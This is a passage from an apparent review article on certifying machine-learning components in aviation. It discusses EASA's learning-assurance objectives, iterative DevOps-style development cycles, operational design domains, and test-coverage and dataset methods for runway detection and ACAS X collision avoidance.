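| Highest software level in air traffic management (1 is strictest) | 3 | 2 |
| What a constituent can be | One or more whole software or hardware items | Whole items, or part of one item |
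| Information security and human factors | Included | Left for separate reports |

The fourth row matters to air traffic suppliers because the draft standard would let them develop a learned component at a level that EASA does not initially plan to accept. mefby reports that Issue 03 also allows a constituent to be part of a component, so the difference over constituents may disappear.

### Objectives that may be impossible to verify

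Christensen and colleagues report a criticism from earlier work that, although the general process is acceptable, engineers can verify some of EASA's objectives only by running tests and cannot verify others at all.

EASA asks for a model that is stable throughout its operational design domain (ODD), but a team can test only a sample of the possible images. EASA also asks for complete datasets, but its research found that judging completeness takes several methods, chosen case by case, and usually a lot of expert judgement. Mathematical proof could help with robustness, but EASA says current methods appear limited to local evaluations, which cover small regions around particular inputs.

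The requirement for generalisation bounds is the clearest example of an objective that may be unachievable. These bounds limit how far performance on new data can fall below performance in development. EASA admits that the theoretical bounds for large neural networks are often too loose to be useful unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data, and it lets applicants calculate a bound from a large test set instead. This makes the objective achievable in some cases, but it also turns it into another empirical objective.

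Conventional aviation software also has to pass tests, so relying on them is not a fault in itself. But a trained network has no traceable code to review, so most of the evidence for it has to come from tests and data. The criticism is therefore more serious at higher assurance levels, because a test sample that gives enough confidence for Level D may be far too small for Level A.

EASA has responded partly by looking for better methods. It set up a research project called MLEAP to investigate what EASA calls the "challenging objectives" of the W-shaped process. The project worked on generalisation, data completeness and robustness. EASA also worked with the avionics company Collins Aerospace on mathematical proof, using a model that estimates the remaining useful life of equipment. Collins Aerospace (2023) reports that the partners proposed proof methods as a way to meet several key objectives.

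Regulators also accept that some uncertainty will remain. EASA says it excludes Levels A and B partly because applicants lack ways to meet the hardest objectives. It also asks applicants to reduce the risk that remains when they cannot fully explain or verify a model. According to mefby, Issue 03 states that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system, and aims for uncertainty that developers can bound and manage. The committee behind the industry standard similarly treats safety in machine learning as a matter of meeting agreed performance thresholds.

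This is a reasonable answer to the criticism at Levels C and D, where errors have limited consequences. It does not refute the criticism at Levels A and B, and EASA does not claim that it does.

Since engineers cannot trace a network's output to a requirement, EASA proposes in Issue 03 using the OD and ODD as a "proxy" for traceability. An inspector could then confirm that an output occurred under conditions the system was designed for, but not that the output was correct. A runway detector can be wrong even when it is well inside its ODD, on a clear day at a familiar airport.

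### Room for repeated cycles

Developers can go through EASA's W more than once. EASA describes the learning steps as highly iterative and allows MLOps, the machine-learning version of DevOps, in which automated pipelines prepare data, build models and test them. Teams can also start checking the evidence before the other steps are finished. Applicants have to describe the whole process in a plan for learning assurance, and Issue 02 does not prevent them from building that plan around short cycles.

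How much work a cycle takes depends mainly on how far it goes. For example, if the validation set shows that the runway detector often fails in snow, the team can add snowy images and retrain as often as it likes, as long as the new images meet the data requirements and the team tracks every version.

If the weakness first appears in the test set, the same correction takes much more work. Once the developers have used the test set to decide what to change, a good score on it is weaker evidence of how the model will perform on images it has never seen. EASA warns that going back to make changes after testing may invalidate the test set and force the team to create a new, independent one. For a camera-based system, that could mean waiting for another winter to collect images. This is probably the biggest obstacle to frequent releases in Issue 02.

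Other requirements also slow a cycle. People still have to do some of the labelling and judge whether the data are complete. Developers must report every derived requirement (one that does not trace to a higher-level requirement) to the engineers who assess the whole system's safety. If snow was outside the original ODD, the team has to return to the first step and validate the new conditions before relying on any new test results.

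For EASA, as under DO-178C, whether a tool needs qualification depends on whether somebody fully checks its output. An automated pipeline that only sorts images for a human reviewer could therefore go without qualification, but one that approves images by itself would probably need it.

Once a model is in service, EASA permits updates only through offline training and a controlled, documented change process. The FAA expects frequent offline updates, but writes in its roadmap, in a passage quoted by Urban Air Mobility News, that having to assure the safety of each update limits how often updates can happen. Neither agency sets a minimum interval, so a team that produces its safety evidence faster could update more often, though the detailed rules for approving design changes still apply.

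The draft industry standard treats a deployed model as software that either qualifies or does not, but it allows a qualified model to have open problem reports. If a defect is acceptable for safety, the team can release the current version and fix the defect in the next one.

The W-shape ends when the constituent has met its requirements, but Christensen and colleagues propose extending it into operation. Issue 03 may also help, since mefby reports that it allows for "shadow operations", in which a system runs during real operations to gather data. For the runway detector, such flights could supply the new test images each cycle needs, as long as the developers kept them out of training.

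## The repeating cycle of development, validation and operation

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) developed their extension of the W-shaped process by comparing it step by step with the DevOps cycle. In the development half of DevOps, planning corresponds to writing requirements in the W, coding to preparing data and choosing a model, and building to training the model and converting it for the aircraft. The W is stricter about testing because it prescribes tests at every level from the model up to the whole system. But it has no steps for the release, deployment, operation and monitoring that follow in DevOps, so it gives developers no way to revise the requirements based on what they learn from an aircraft in service.

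The DLR group adds steps at both ends of the W and joins the ends, so that data from one version in service are used to design the next.

### Three documents before the W

The cycle starts with the concept of operations (ConOps), a short document that users, customers and developers agree on. For ACAS X, it might require the system to prevent near mid-air collisions and to update its advice once a second. From the ConOps, engineers derive the operational domain (OD), which lists the airspace and weather in which the system has to work and, most importantly for collision avoidance, the other aircraft it may meet. They then write requirements for the system and its subsystems, including the conventional parts. After that, they define the ODD, the operating conditions for the AI/ML constituent, and start the W-shaped process.

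EASA already asks for a ConOps and an OD, but its W-shaped process takes them as inputs. Christensen and colleagues include writing them in the cycle because they expect both to change. Anyone who agreed to the ConOps can request an amendment, and engineers must then at least confirm that the OD and the ODD still hold. The high-level requirements stay fixed so that subsystems built by different teams still fit together, but each subsystem has its own list of detailed requirements that its developers can revise as they go.

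The ODD can be wider than the OD for some parameters. If the aircraft will never fly above 40,000 feet, developers might still train the network on encounters up to 42,000, because otherwise it would have few examples near the limit.

Each of the three documents has a matching test, and engineers run the tests in reverse order:

1. In the ODD verification, they show that the constituent works throughout its ODD.
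2. After the ordinary subsystem and system tests, they repeat the ODD tests on the complete system, this time against the OD.
3. In the acceptance test, the people who agreed on the ConOps check that they have got what they asked for.

The acceptance test is validation in the aviation sense. A network could reproduce the ACAS X tables perfectly and still fail the test if, for example, its advice changed too often for a pilot to follow.

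A team that repeats the cycle many times needs these tests to take little time and effort. Every element of the ODD has a range of values, so a program can generate test cases from the ODD. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2024) worked on this for ACAS X in *Automated Scenario Generation from Operational Design Domain Model*. Deciding when there are enough cases is harder. Altitude, for instance, can take any value within its range, and Christensen and colleagues call measuring coverage a complex problem that researchers are still working on. The ODD verification therefore has no agreed criterion for passing, although the team has to repeat it for every version.

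### Four steps after it

The four steps from DevOps follow the acceptance test. Christensen and colleagues use two examples, one at each end of the risk scale, to show how much these steps depend on the assurance level.

| Step | Film recommender (level E) | ACAS X (level B) |
|---|---|---|
| Release | No certification | Extensive certification work for every version |
| Deploy | Automatic download, perhaps after a weekly check for updates | Installation on each aircraft, which can take weeks to years if it waits for maintenance or new hardware |
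| Operate | A poor suggestion has no effect on safety | A wrong advisory can contribute to a collision |
| Monitor | Simplest, because monitoring grows more complex towards level A | Accuracy in different conditions, whether each encounter was inside the OD and ODD, and a log of failures |

The AI Level has little influence on whether a system needs certification. If the airline adds a chatbot that helps passengers choose a film, the recommender moves from AI Level 1 to AI Level 2, but it would most likely still not need certification.

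In the framework's deployment step, software can change every few weeks, but aircraft hardware cannot. If an improved network needs a faster processor, the whole fleet may have to wait for a hardware project run on the ordinary V-model. Christensen and colleagues leave open how to coordinate the two schedules.

They expect monitoring to take the most effort, because data from the aircraft would have to go back to the developers, which is still uncommon in aviation. The developers and the airline would have to agree on what to record and how to protect the privacy of passengers and the airline. There is no guidance yet on how much data has to be returned or how to get it off the aircraft securely. An iteration only really ends when this data arrives, because the next iteration is based on it.

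### A fast cycle and a slow one

Nobody can improve collision avoidance by trying new versions on passengers, so Christensen and colleagues split the operations phase into two cycles.

In the fast cycle, the developers release each new version to a flight simulator instead of an aircraft, operate and monitor it there, and use the results to retrain it. If the simulated flights show that the network advises a climb too late when two aircraft approach at once, the developers can retrain it on more encounters of that kind and run the simulation again without involving the authority. The slow cycle begins once the system reaches what the framework calls "a certain maturity". That version is certified and installed on aircraft, and the developers may need years to produce a successor from the data it gathers there.

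The company in Umer's study of Scrum also produced evidence every month but sought approval only for the finished release. A learned component makes this harder for several reasons.

One problem is that nobody has defined maturity. Christensen and colleagues reasonably say that the number of fast iterations depends too much on the system to fix in advance, but they offer no alternative criterion, such as a maximum rate of wrong advisories in each part of the ODD. Without a criterion, the fast cycle ends when the team runs out of time or money, or when the developers feel confident.

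The simulator also has to resemble the world closely enough. For ACAS X it probably does, because the network's inputs are distances, angles and speeds, which a simulator can produce exactly. A runway detector needs images, and a team could spend months improving its performance on simulated fog that doesn't look like real fog. The DLR group accepts that simulated data are cheap and plentiful but limited in quality, and recommends mixing them with real data. When a reviewer of the article asked for the best balance, Christensen and colleagues replied that it depends on the use case.

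Fast cycles also use up tests, for the reason EASA gives in its warning about test sets. This problem is easier to solve in a simulator, where a team can generate new encounters and withhold them from the developers.

Finally, a neural ACAS X would stop at the release step in Europe today, because of EASA's exclusion of learned items at level B.

### Two attempts on collision avoidance

Parts of the cycle existed before the framework did. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (September 2024), in *Applying Model-Based System Engineering and DEVOPS*, put AI-based versions of ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu into a simulation to find out whether a DevOps team could also follow EASA's W. They used model-based systems engineering, which keeps the requirements and the design in one linked model instead of in separate documents. They worked from high-level requirements down to the subsystems and then through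 to testing. Everyone involved could consult the same model, which the group considers an efficient way to manage a complicated project.

Stefani and colleagues ran two scenarios, each with several intruding aircraft. The system had to avoid them by turning in one scenario and by climbing or descending in the other, and it succeeded in both. The results show that the parts work together, but two encounters are too few of those an airliner could meet to show much about how safe the system is. The results also do not show that the DevOps approach found errors sooner than a single pass through the W would have.

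A few weeks later, App, Voth and colleagues presented "An Agile Framework for Developing AI Applications in Safety Critical Systems" at the German aerospace congress in Hamburg. Three of the paper's six authors, including Stefani, later co-wrote the 2025 framework. That framework cites the paper as a sign of scientists' growing interest in agile methods.

Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, concentrate on the documents before the W. EASA tells developers that they must define a ConOps, an OD and an ODD but does not tell them how. The framework divides the work into five steps, each of which produces something that the next step needs:

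1. Developers write the ConOps. It describes the present system, the reasons for changing it, the proposed system, the division of tasks between people and AI, and a set of operational scenarios. Some scenarios must take the system outside its intended conditions, so that everyone can see what the fallback is.
2. They set out the OD as a table.
3. They break the system down into functions and decide which of them the AI/ML constituent will perform.
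4. They derive the ODD, with the range and the distribution of each parameter.
5. They use the ODD to choose the inputs and the architecture of the model.

The steps are partly iterative, so developers can go back and refine an earlier result. They do most of the work, but they have to write the scenarios so that people without technical training can follow them.

The group tried the method on PYCASX, an open-source collision-avoidance program that uses neural networks to compress its tables. The master's thesis behind the article, *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (Werner, 2025), defines separate ODDs for the part that gives vertical advice and the part that gives horizontal advice. It checks the result of each step against requirements drawn from EASA's objectives, which gives each step a clear end. It concludes that a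 developer can meet most of these requirements.

The main result is a more detailed ODD than earlier ones for the same use. Werner compares the horizontal ODD with one from EASA's MLEAP project, which gives ranges for six quantities, such as the distance to the intruder and the speeds of both aircraft. More detail should help developers collect data and write tests. The result would be more convincing if the added detail had exposed a mistake, such as a network that fails in a condition the coarser ODD left out. The method also covers only seven of EASA's objectives. Werner and colleagues say this is not enough for a complete assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

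### HUCAN's assessment cycle for air traffic management

The DLR frameworks mostly cover the model and its documentation. HUCAN, a project in the European air traffic research programme SESAR, deals with the people who use the system and with when a research project starts to consider certification. In *HUCAN*, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues describe a cycle of assessing an immature design, returning the findings to the designers and repeating the process as the design matures. The cycle applies to automation in general, including AI.

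Before each assessment, the team establishes how automated and how mature the system is. It rates maturity on two scales, one for the technology itself and one for the technology's readiness for its human users. The team also decides which EASA objectives apply and which of ten performance areas to examine. These include safety, security, human factors, legal liability and environmental sustainability.

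The assessment itself has seven steps. Imagine a tool that suggests to air traffic controllers the order in which aircraft should land:

1. The team agrees with the people affected on the scope and on what will count as acceptable performance.
2. It describes the tool, the controllers' tasks and the airport's procedures, and writes down its assumptions.
3. It lists everything that can vary, from ordinary radio delays to a severe storm or a controller who misreads the screen.
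4. It combines these into critical scenarios. In one, a controller accepts a landing order that the tool worked out just before a runway closed.
5. It assesses each scenario, with calculations where possible and expert judgement elsewhere.
6. It puts the results for all the areas together and compares them with the criteria from step 1.
7. If the results are too uncertain to support a decision, it gets better data or better methods and repeats step 5.

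Step 6 of HUCAN is the clearest rule among these proposals for ending an iteration. If the performance is unacceptable, the designers change the design, which stays at the same maturity level. If the performance is acceptable, they refine the requirements and move to the next level. If it is unclear whether the performance is acceptable, the assessment continues. Users of the DLR framework could apply this rule to decide when a model is ready to leave the fast cycle.

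HUCAN also extends the team beyond engineers and AI developers to include human-factors specialists, operational experts and regulators, who explain how new guidance applies. This makes sense for the landing tool, because the dangerous scenario depends as much on the controller as on the model.

HUCAN offers a toolbox of 15 methods, such as structured hazard studies and simulations with real operators, but none for learning assurance. The team left learning assurance out because other researchers had already produced plenty of methods for it. Developers who used HUCAN alone would learn a lot about how controllers might misuse a landing order, but little about whether the network had learned to compute it correctly. They would need to combine HUCAN with the W or something like the DLR framework.

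Representatives of other SESAR projects that use AI helped shape HUCAN's method in two workshops, and an expert group that included EASA reviewed the results. The experts thought the approach sound and useful, but the developers and prospective users among them said it was difficult to apply. They asked for practical instructions and for a toolbox closer to the way industry already validates its systems. Lanzi and colleagues write that the method still has to be applied to several use cases.

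### What has been tried and measured

The 2025 framework has not been tried either. When a reviewer asked whether the article could include a pilot study, Christensen and colleagues answered "Unfortunately, not". Another reviewer asked about cost. Christensen and colleagues replied that cost depends on the use case and that a proper discussion was outside the article's scope. They promised a further paper that would apply the framework to a real problem and discuss its cost. The published article says that the process will require a larger investment at the start but will eventually help to certify updated versions faster and more cheaply. This is plausible, but no figures support it.

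The DLR group also concludes that its framework appears compatible with the future industry standard, ARP6983 / ED-324. It compared the framework with one chapter of the second draft, from 2021. The committee had reached its seventh draft by 2025, so somebody should repeat the comparison.

*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) describes another life cycle of this kind, and is just as theoretical. It draws on standards, earlier research and expert interviews, and adds checks for changes in the data and supervision of retraining once a system is in service. It finds that practical guidance for the operational phase is still vague or left to developers and operators.

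DLR has tried a complete loop on automated service robots in its *AI in the Loop* project. Its engineers work with the company IAV and Mittweida University of Applied Sciences on equipment that lets AI models learn, retrain and be monitored while in use. The partners plan to adapt what they learn to safety-critical uses later. The software for delivering and monitoring models may well carry over to aircraft, but learning during operation will not as long as EASA requires frozen models.

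Only the early documents and the development steps of the cycle have been tried for aviation, the documents on an open-source program and the steps in a simulator. There seems to be no published case of a learned component that went into service on an aircraft, sent back data and returned as an approved new version. There also seem to be no measurements of how much time any of these frameworks saves or how many errors it finds. The figures from Umer and the Munich group are for conventional software, which doesn't require collecting new images or retraining a network.

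A useful trial could compare a single pass through the W with the fast cycle, without needing a certified aircraft. Two teams could start from the same faulty network, each using one of the two methods. An independent group could then count the faults left in each network and the hours each team spent.

### The temptation to leave safety until later

A team that can retrain a model every day gets a better score every day, but safety analysis brings no such reward, so the team may neglect it. The two-speed cycle could make this worse, because Christensen and colleagues recommend that developers of high-level systems go through several rounds before they submit anything for certification. A team might follow that advice for a year, raise its network's accuracy in the simulator, and only then learn from the safety engineers that the design has no fallback for a failed sensor.

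According to Lanzi and colleagues, developers in research projects begin with data quality and making the model explainable. Without a plan that ties each stage of development to the certification objectives, they may not later address robustness or how the system behaves as it fails. Applying certification rules late can force an expensive redesign or, in the worst case, prevent certification.

A waterfall project can postpone the difficult questions just as long as a project with short cycles, and it gets fewer chances to correct the answers. Lanzi and colleagues point out the risk of a more traditional habit, in which developers take a technology most of the way to maturity before they talk to the authority.

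Their reply is "certification by design", which means including the certification objectives in the first version of the design and checking them again in every iteration. This is the best answer available, mainly because step 6 prevents a design with an unacceptable safety result from moving up a level, however accurate it is. Developers can also get an outside opinion before they apply for approval, because EASA offers contracts under which they can discuss a design with the agency.

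HUCAN matches the depth of each assessment to the maturity of the design. This is sensible but has two weaknesses. A hurried team can use it as an excuse to do very little at first, and the team applies the rule to its own work. Umer's project was better protected because certification staff worked in the sprints and the authority reviewed the work halfway through, but its software was conventional.

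A full HUCAN assessment after every overnight training run would also halt the fast cycle. Engineers should be able to keep the hazard analysis separate from that cycle. For ACAS X, the hazard analysis covers what a wrong advisory can do to two aircraft, which stays the same after retraining. Retraining changes how often the network is wrong and in which encounters, so the safety engineers need those results from every version they might keep. They would reopen the hazard analysis when the ConOps, the OD or the system requirements change, or when errors become concentrated in the most dangerous encounters. Christensen and colleagues already require engineers to recheck the OD and the ODD whenever the ConOps changes, and could extend that rule to the hazard analysis.

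## Turning operating conditions into datasets and tests

A team that rechecks its operating conditions in every cycle needs them in a form that a program can read, but a ConOps is written in plain language. For a landing aid, it might describe a crew flying a straight approach to a large airport on a hazy morning while the system confirms where the runway is. Engineers turn such scenarios into an OD by identifying what can vary in them and over what range.

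### From a ConOps to a table of conditions

Werner and colleagues group the variables into scenery (such as the runway and its markings), environment (such as weather and light), and dynamic elements (including other aircraft and the system's own aircraft). Each variable has a row in a table, with a range of values and a mark that shows whether the system must work or stay off in those conditions. Developers who leave out a variable assume that it does not affect the system, and they have to check that assumption. If they leave out wet runways, for instance, they have to check that reflections do not impair the detector.

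The ODD is a more detailed table of the same kind for the AI/ML constituent. It adds two columns and a heading for conditions that come from the rest of the system. One column gives the expected distribution of each variable, because any estimate of how a model will perform on new data assumes that the new data follow the same distribution as the old. The other names the sensor that supplies the value. Some rows will have no sensor. For example, a camera records haze in its images but does not measure it.

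Anyone who borrows methods from the car industry has to translate the terms. In the car standards, the OD is the set of all possible operating conditions, and the ODD is the part in which the automated driving system has to work. Christensen and colleagues note that EASA uses "OD" for what carmakers call the ODD, and uses "ODD" only for the AI/ML constituent. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) connects EASA's choice with data. Developers need limits on what the model sees in training and in flight, and a definition for the whole vehicle does not provide them.

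### The ODD of a runway detector

Cappi and colleagues, from Airbus and several French research and transport organisations, worked through how to translate the landing system's operating conditions into conditions for the detector. The geometry was manageable because six numbers describe the aircraft's position and orientation, and together with the camera's focal length they determine where the runway can appear in the image.

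The content of the image was harder to define. At first the team could describe its ODD only as the infinite set of images that a camera might see while landing, which was too broad to guide data collection. They proposed translating system-level conditions into image properties. For example, weather would become a range of contrast and brightness.

Cappi and colleagues also had to narrow the task. The runway must have the standard painted stripes at its start, it must be fully visible, and the aircraft must be in the approach path of only one runway. They send these restrictions back to the system's designers for negotiation, because the landing system still has to do something sensible at an airport with two parallel runways.

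The table below gives a possible ODD. The ranges in the first six rows come from *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), which describes the latest version of an open dataset of runway images. The rows for light and visibility, the distributions and the numbers of intervals are illustrative.

| Parameter | Range | Expected distribution in service | Intervals for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
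| Distance to the runway threshold | 280 to 6,000 m | Nearly even, since every approach passes through the whole range | 10 |
| Glide angle | 1.8° to 5.2° | Sharp peak near 3° | 10 |
| Sideways angle from the centreline | Up to 3° either side | Peak at zero | 10 |
| Yaw relative to the runway | Up to 24° either side (18.5° within 2,500 m) | Peak at zero, wider in crosswinds | 10 |
| Pitch | 15° nose-down to 5° nose-up | Narrow peak that depends on the aircraft type | 10 |
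| Roll | Up to 30° either side (15° within 4,500 m, 10° within 2,500 m) | Peak at zero | 10 |
| Light | Bright day, overcast day, dawn or dusk, low sun ahead | Follows each airport's timetable | 4 |
| Visibility | 3 km to more than 10 km | Mostly above 10 km, from weather records | 5 |

Some of the ranges depend on one another. An aircraft 6 km out may still be turning towards the runway, so the ODD allows it far more roll than an aircraft about to land. If visibility is 3 km, no detector can find the runway from 6 km.

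### From the table to test cases

*From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems* describes a tool that Torens, Gupta and colleagues at DLR and Clausthal University of Technology built for writing such tables. An engineer draws a tree of everything in the scene and sets limits for each branch. These limits form the OD. The engineer then selects narrower limits for the ODD, and the tool exports them as a structured text file. In one example, a drone looks for people on its landing spot. Its ODD allows altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second, and no more than 10 degrees of pitch or roll. The same file can configure a monitor that warns when the aircraft leaves the ODD.

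Once the limits are in a file, a program can pick a value for each parameter, write them into a scenario, run the simulator, and compare the recorded result with the requirement. *From the Concept of Operations towards an Operational Design Domain* (Stefani, Anilkumar Girija and colleagues, 2023) describes DLR's first attempt at this for collision avoidance, which produced 50 scenarios. *Automated Scenario Generation from Operational Design Domain Model for Testing AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) generated 1,800 near-collisions between two aircraft. The FlightGear simulator ran them automatically, and the framework logged the ACAS X advisories and checked them against requirements set in advance.

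Bougacha and colleagues do the same for runway images. Each scenario file gives the image size, the camera's field of view, the aircraft's position and attitude, the runway and the time. For example, a file can describe an approach to runway 14R at Toulouse at 10 a.m. Five programs can then draw the scene: Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS and the flight simulators X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator. The generator can calculate the correct label for every image from the known positions of the runway's corners. Drawing about 30,000 images takes one program 15 to 40 hours, and labelling them takes a few minutes.

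The labels are only as accurate as the coordinates, and the same coordinates can fall in slightly different places in different programs. An error of a few metres at a corner makes the label useless. So the researchers pointed a virtual camera straight down at each runway end in each program, discarded the bad pictures by hand, and used a neural network to find the painted stripes and correct the coordinates. The labels used to test one network therefore come partly from another. An applicant for certification would have to check the second network's output or qualify that network as a tool.

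### How much of the ODD the tests reach

EASA expects test data to cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", and leaves the applicant to work out what is necessary. The strictest reading requires a test in every combination of parameter intervals. For the runway detector, six parameters with ten intervals each give a million combinations, and four kinds of light and five bands of visibility raise that to 20 million. The tighter limits on roll and yaw near the runway remove a little under half of them, leaving 11 million. Generating one image of a single runway for each remaining combination would take one of the LARD programs between seven and twenty months.

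The pairwise check that EASA asks for needs far fewer tests. The table contains 2,060 pairs of values, including impossible ones, and each test covers 28 of them. A program would need at least 100 tests, and probably fewer than 200, to cover them all.

Both counts depend on how finely the team divides the ranges. The team can list every lighting condition, but glide angle is continuous, so there are always more values to test between 3.0° and 3.1°. If the team halves the intervals of the six geometric parameters, the full grid grows 64-fold to 1.28 billion combinations (again before removing the impossible ones), and a fault could still lie between two neighbouring tests. The team therefore has to decide when the intervals are narrow enough and justify that decision.

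In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) try to make the strict reading feasible. Their method merges related parameters where this is safe, works out how the rest depend on one another, and removes combinations that are impossible or harmless before dividing what remains into intervals.

The test case was VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. The full grid had 100 intervals for the other aircraft's relative altitude, 32 for the vertical speed of each aircraft, 60 for the seconds until the two aircraft are closest, and nine possible previous advisories, which makes 55,296,000 combinations. Each altitude interval was 30 feet, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320. Aircraft height is a sensible physical basis for the interval, but it does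 not limit how abruptly a neural network's output can change.

The group first fixed the previous advisory and the intruder's vertical speed, which left 192,000 combinations. Then it removed encounters that could not become a near-collision, using the greatest vertical distance *h* from which the aircraft could still come within 100 feet of the intruder's altitude in the time left:

*h* = 100 ft + (3,200 ft per minute × time left), up to the ODD's limit of 1,500 ft

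Ten seconds before the closest point, for example, *h* is about 630 feet, so the tests can leave out an intruder 1,000 feet above. The group also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 combinations.

Earlier simulations had produced 1.97 million rows of data, but these covered only 2,001 of those combinations, or 2.6%. A large dataset can leave most of an ODD uncovered if nobody designed it for coverage. The program lists the missing combinations, and developers can turn these into new scenarios and count again. This suits short cycles well, though Stefani and colleagues did not fill the gaps themselves.

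The claim that the reduction discards no safety-relevant combination seems too strong. Almost all of the reduction comes from fixing two variables, so a test set could score 100% without including a climbing intruder or eight of the nine previous advisories. Removing cases where the aircraft are moving apart is also risky, because a faulty network might issue an advisory that sends a descending pilot back up towards the other aircraft. The altitude limit is safer, since it allows for the fastest climb or descent the ODD permits, as long as the intruder flies level.

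Full coverage would not show that the network's advice is right either, because a single test anywhere in a combination counts as covering it, whatever the network outputs. Stefani and colleagues describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

### Complete datasets and representative ones

EASA wants datasets to be both complete and representative, but the two aims conflict. If one landing in a thousand happens in thick haze, a representative set of 10,000 images has about ten taken in haze, too few to learn much about that condition. A set with equal numbers of images from every condition has plenty, but the detector's average score on it does not predict how the detector will do in service.

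*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows how much the mix of test data can distort measured accuracy, using the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The program scores 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, it scores 90.7%. For the same reason, Wiesbrock rejects pairwise tests as a basis for statistical claims unless the tester also knows how common each condition is.

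The remedy is to add probabilities to the ODD. Experts state how common each condition is on its own and describe the main dependencies, for instance that summer is warmer than winter. An algorithm then calculates the probability of each combination. Developers can use these probabilities to select representative tests or to reweight results they already have. Reweighting is probably more valuable for a team with short cycles, because the team can collect images evenly across the ODD and correct the average afterwards. Wiesbrock's worked example is a railway, so someone would still have to find the probabilities for airport approaches.

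In EASA's two-year MLEAP project, the contractors Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative, and drew on more than 80 publications and tools for ways to assess both qualities. They tried the most promising methods on small practice datasets, then on larger ones, and finally on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu.

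EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* describes the results as encouraging but limited. The methods gave some information about images and tables of numbers, but nothing useful about speech. None could isolate even a few of the fifteen factors, mostly because they were designed for other purposes, so several methods and expert judgement are needed. The contractors also recommend checking the data in two ways, using the ODD to determine in advance what to collect and the trained model's behaviour to find where the data are still biased or thin. The second check is only possible after training, which is a good reason to repeat the cycle.

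### What the LARD datasets cover

Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) published the first LARD dataset and its image generator in *LARD*. The dataset consists mostly of synthetic images from Google Earth, but also includes hand-labelled footage of real landings. Cappi and colleagues used it to practise writing data quality requirements, which cover the suitability of the source, the accuracy of the labels, completeness and representativeness. They note that a distribution may have to depend on the airport, since Toulouse and Montreal have different weather.

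Bougacha and colleagues found that some approaches in the first version were unrealistic and that it covered only single-runway airports, while airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial traffic. For version 2, they took the 300 busiest airports and dropped those with poor satellite images, which left 260 airports with about 980 runways. They divided the approach into three segments by distance and drew ten random positions in each segment for every runway. They assigned half the airports to training and half to testing, so no test runway appears in the training data.

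That gives about 29,400 positions. With only good light and clear air, they can fill at most 5.5% of the feasible combinations in the table above, so coverage of the geometry is very low by the strict standard. But they should include dozens of examples of nearly every feasible pair, which is good coverage by the pairwise standard.

The dataset is more complete than representative, because the generator draws random values evenly across each range, whereas real approaches cluster around a glide angle of 3°. The generator can also draw from bell-shaped distributions or replay recorded flights, so a team could use the same tools to produce a second, more realistic test set.

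Quality control also adds bias. The five programs should have produced about 147,000 images, but around 110,000 were kept. Some of the rejected positions were inside a hillside, and other images had smeared or missing runway markings. Removing them was right, but it left fewer images of hilly or badly photographed airports, regardless of how often aircraft land there.

Weather is a larger gap. Virtual globes such as Google Earth cannot simulate clouds and have little support for night scenes. The two flight simulators can produce bad weather, but Bougacha and colleagues left it out to keep the five sources comparable. The dataset therefore contains almost nothing for the last two rows of the table. Using several sources makes a detector less likely to learn the quirks of one of them, but real footage is still needed to reveal features of real runways that all five lack. That footage is expensive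 because people have to label it.

### Deriving the conditions from data

Experts can list the range of each parameter, but often can't say which combinations occur. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, work backwards from recorded conditions to an ODD. Each record that belongs in the ODD becomes an anchor point. A new condition gets an affinity to each anchor, which is 1 at the anchor itself and falls towards 0 with distance along a bell-shaped curve. The method combines the affinities *a*₁ to *a*ₙ into one score:

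*a* = 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)…(1 − *a*ₙ)

For example, two anchors with an affinity of 0.5 each give a combined score of 0.75. The condition counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. Developers decide what share of valid conditions they will accept excluding by mistake, and the method uses held-out records to set the threshold accordingly.

The bell curves are wider where records are dense and narrower around isolated ones, so a single stray record adds only a small region. If developers also have records of conditions that must be excluded, the program narrows the nearest curves until all of those records score below a chosen limit.

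The group tested this on the vertical and horizontal parts of a preliminary neural ACAS X, for which it already knew the correct ODD. It used 622,110 anchors for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal part, with a million test conditions for each. More than 99% of the conditions that the method accepted were inside the ODD. But with the threshold set to exclude 10% of valid records, the method accepted only 59% of the test conditions inside the vertical ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal one, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of either.

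A simpler technique is to draw the smallest boundary without dents or holes, called a convex hull, around all the records. In a test with a forbidden region inside the vertical ODD, the convex hull wrongly accepted 55% of the points from that region. The new method accepted 4%, or 0.6% when given examples of forbidden conditions.

Missing valid conditions is safer than including unsafe ones, but Christensen and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation. The method finds where data are plentiful, so an unsafe condition that appears often in the records will end up inside the ODD. They have not tested the method with wrongly labelled records or with conditions that change between development and service. In a sparse test with five parameters, the size of the region at a fixed threshold depended heavily on one setting.

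Deriving an ODD from a dataset also risks circular reasoning. The dataset will always appear to cover that ODD well, so developers cannot use the ODD to show that the same data are complete. The method would be more useful for checking a table that experts wrote independently. Conditions in the records but not in the table may point to a mistake in the table, and parts of the table without records show where to collect data next.

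### Widening the ODD in a later cycle

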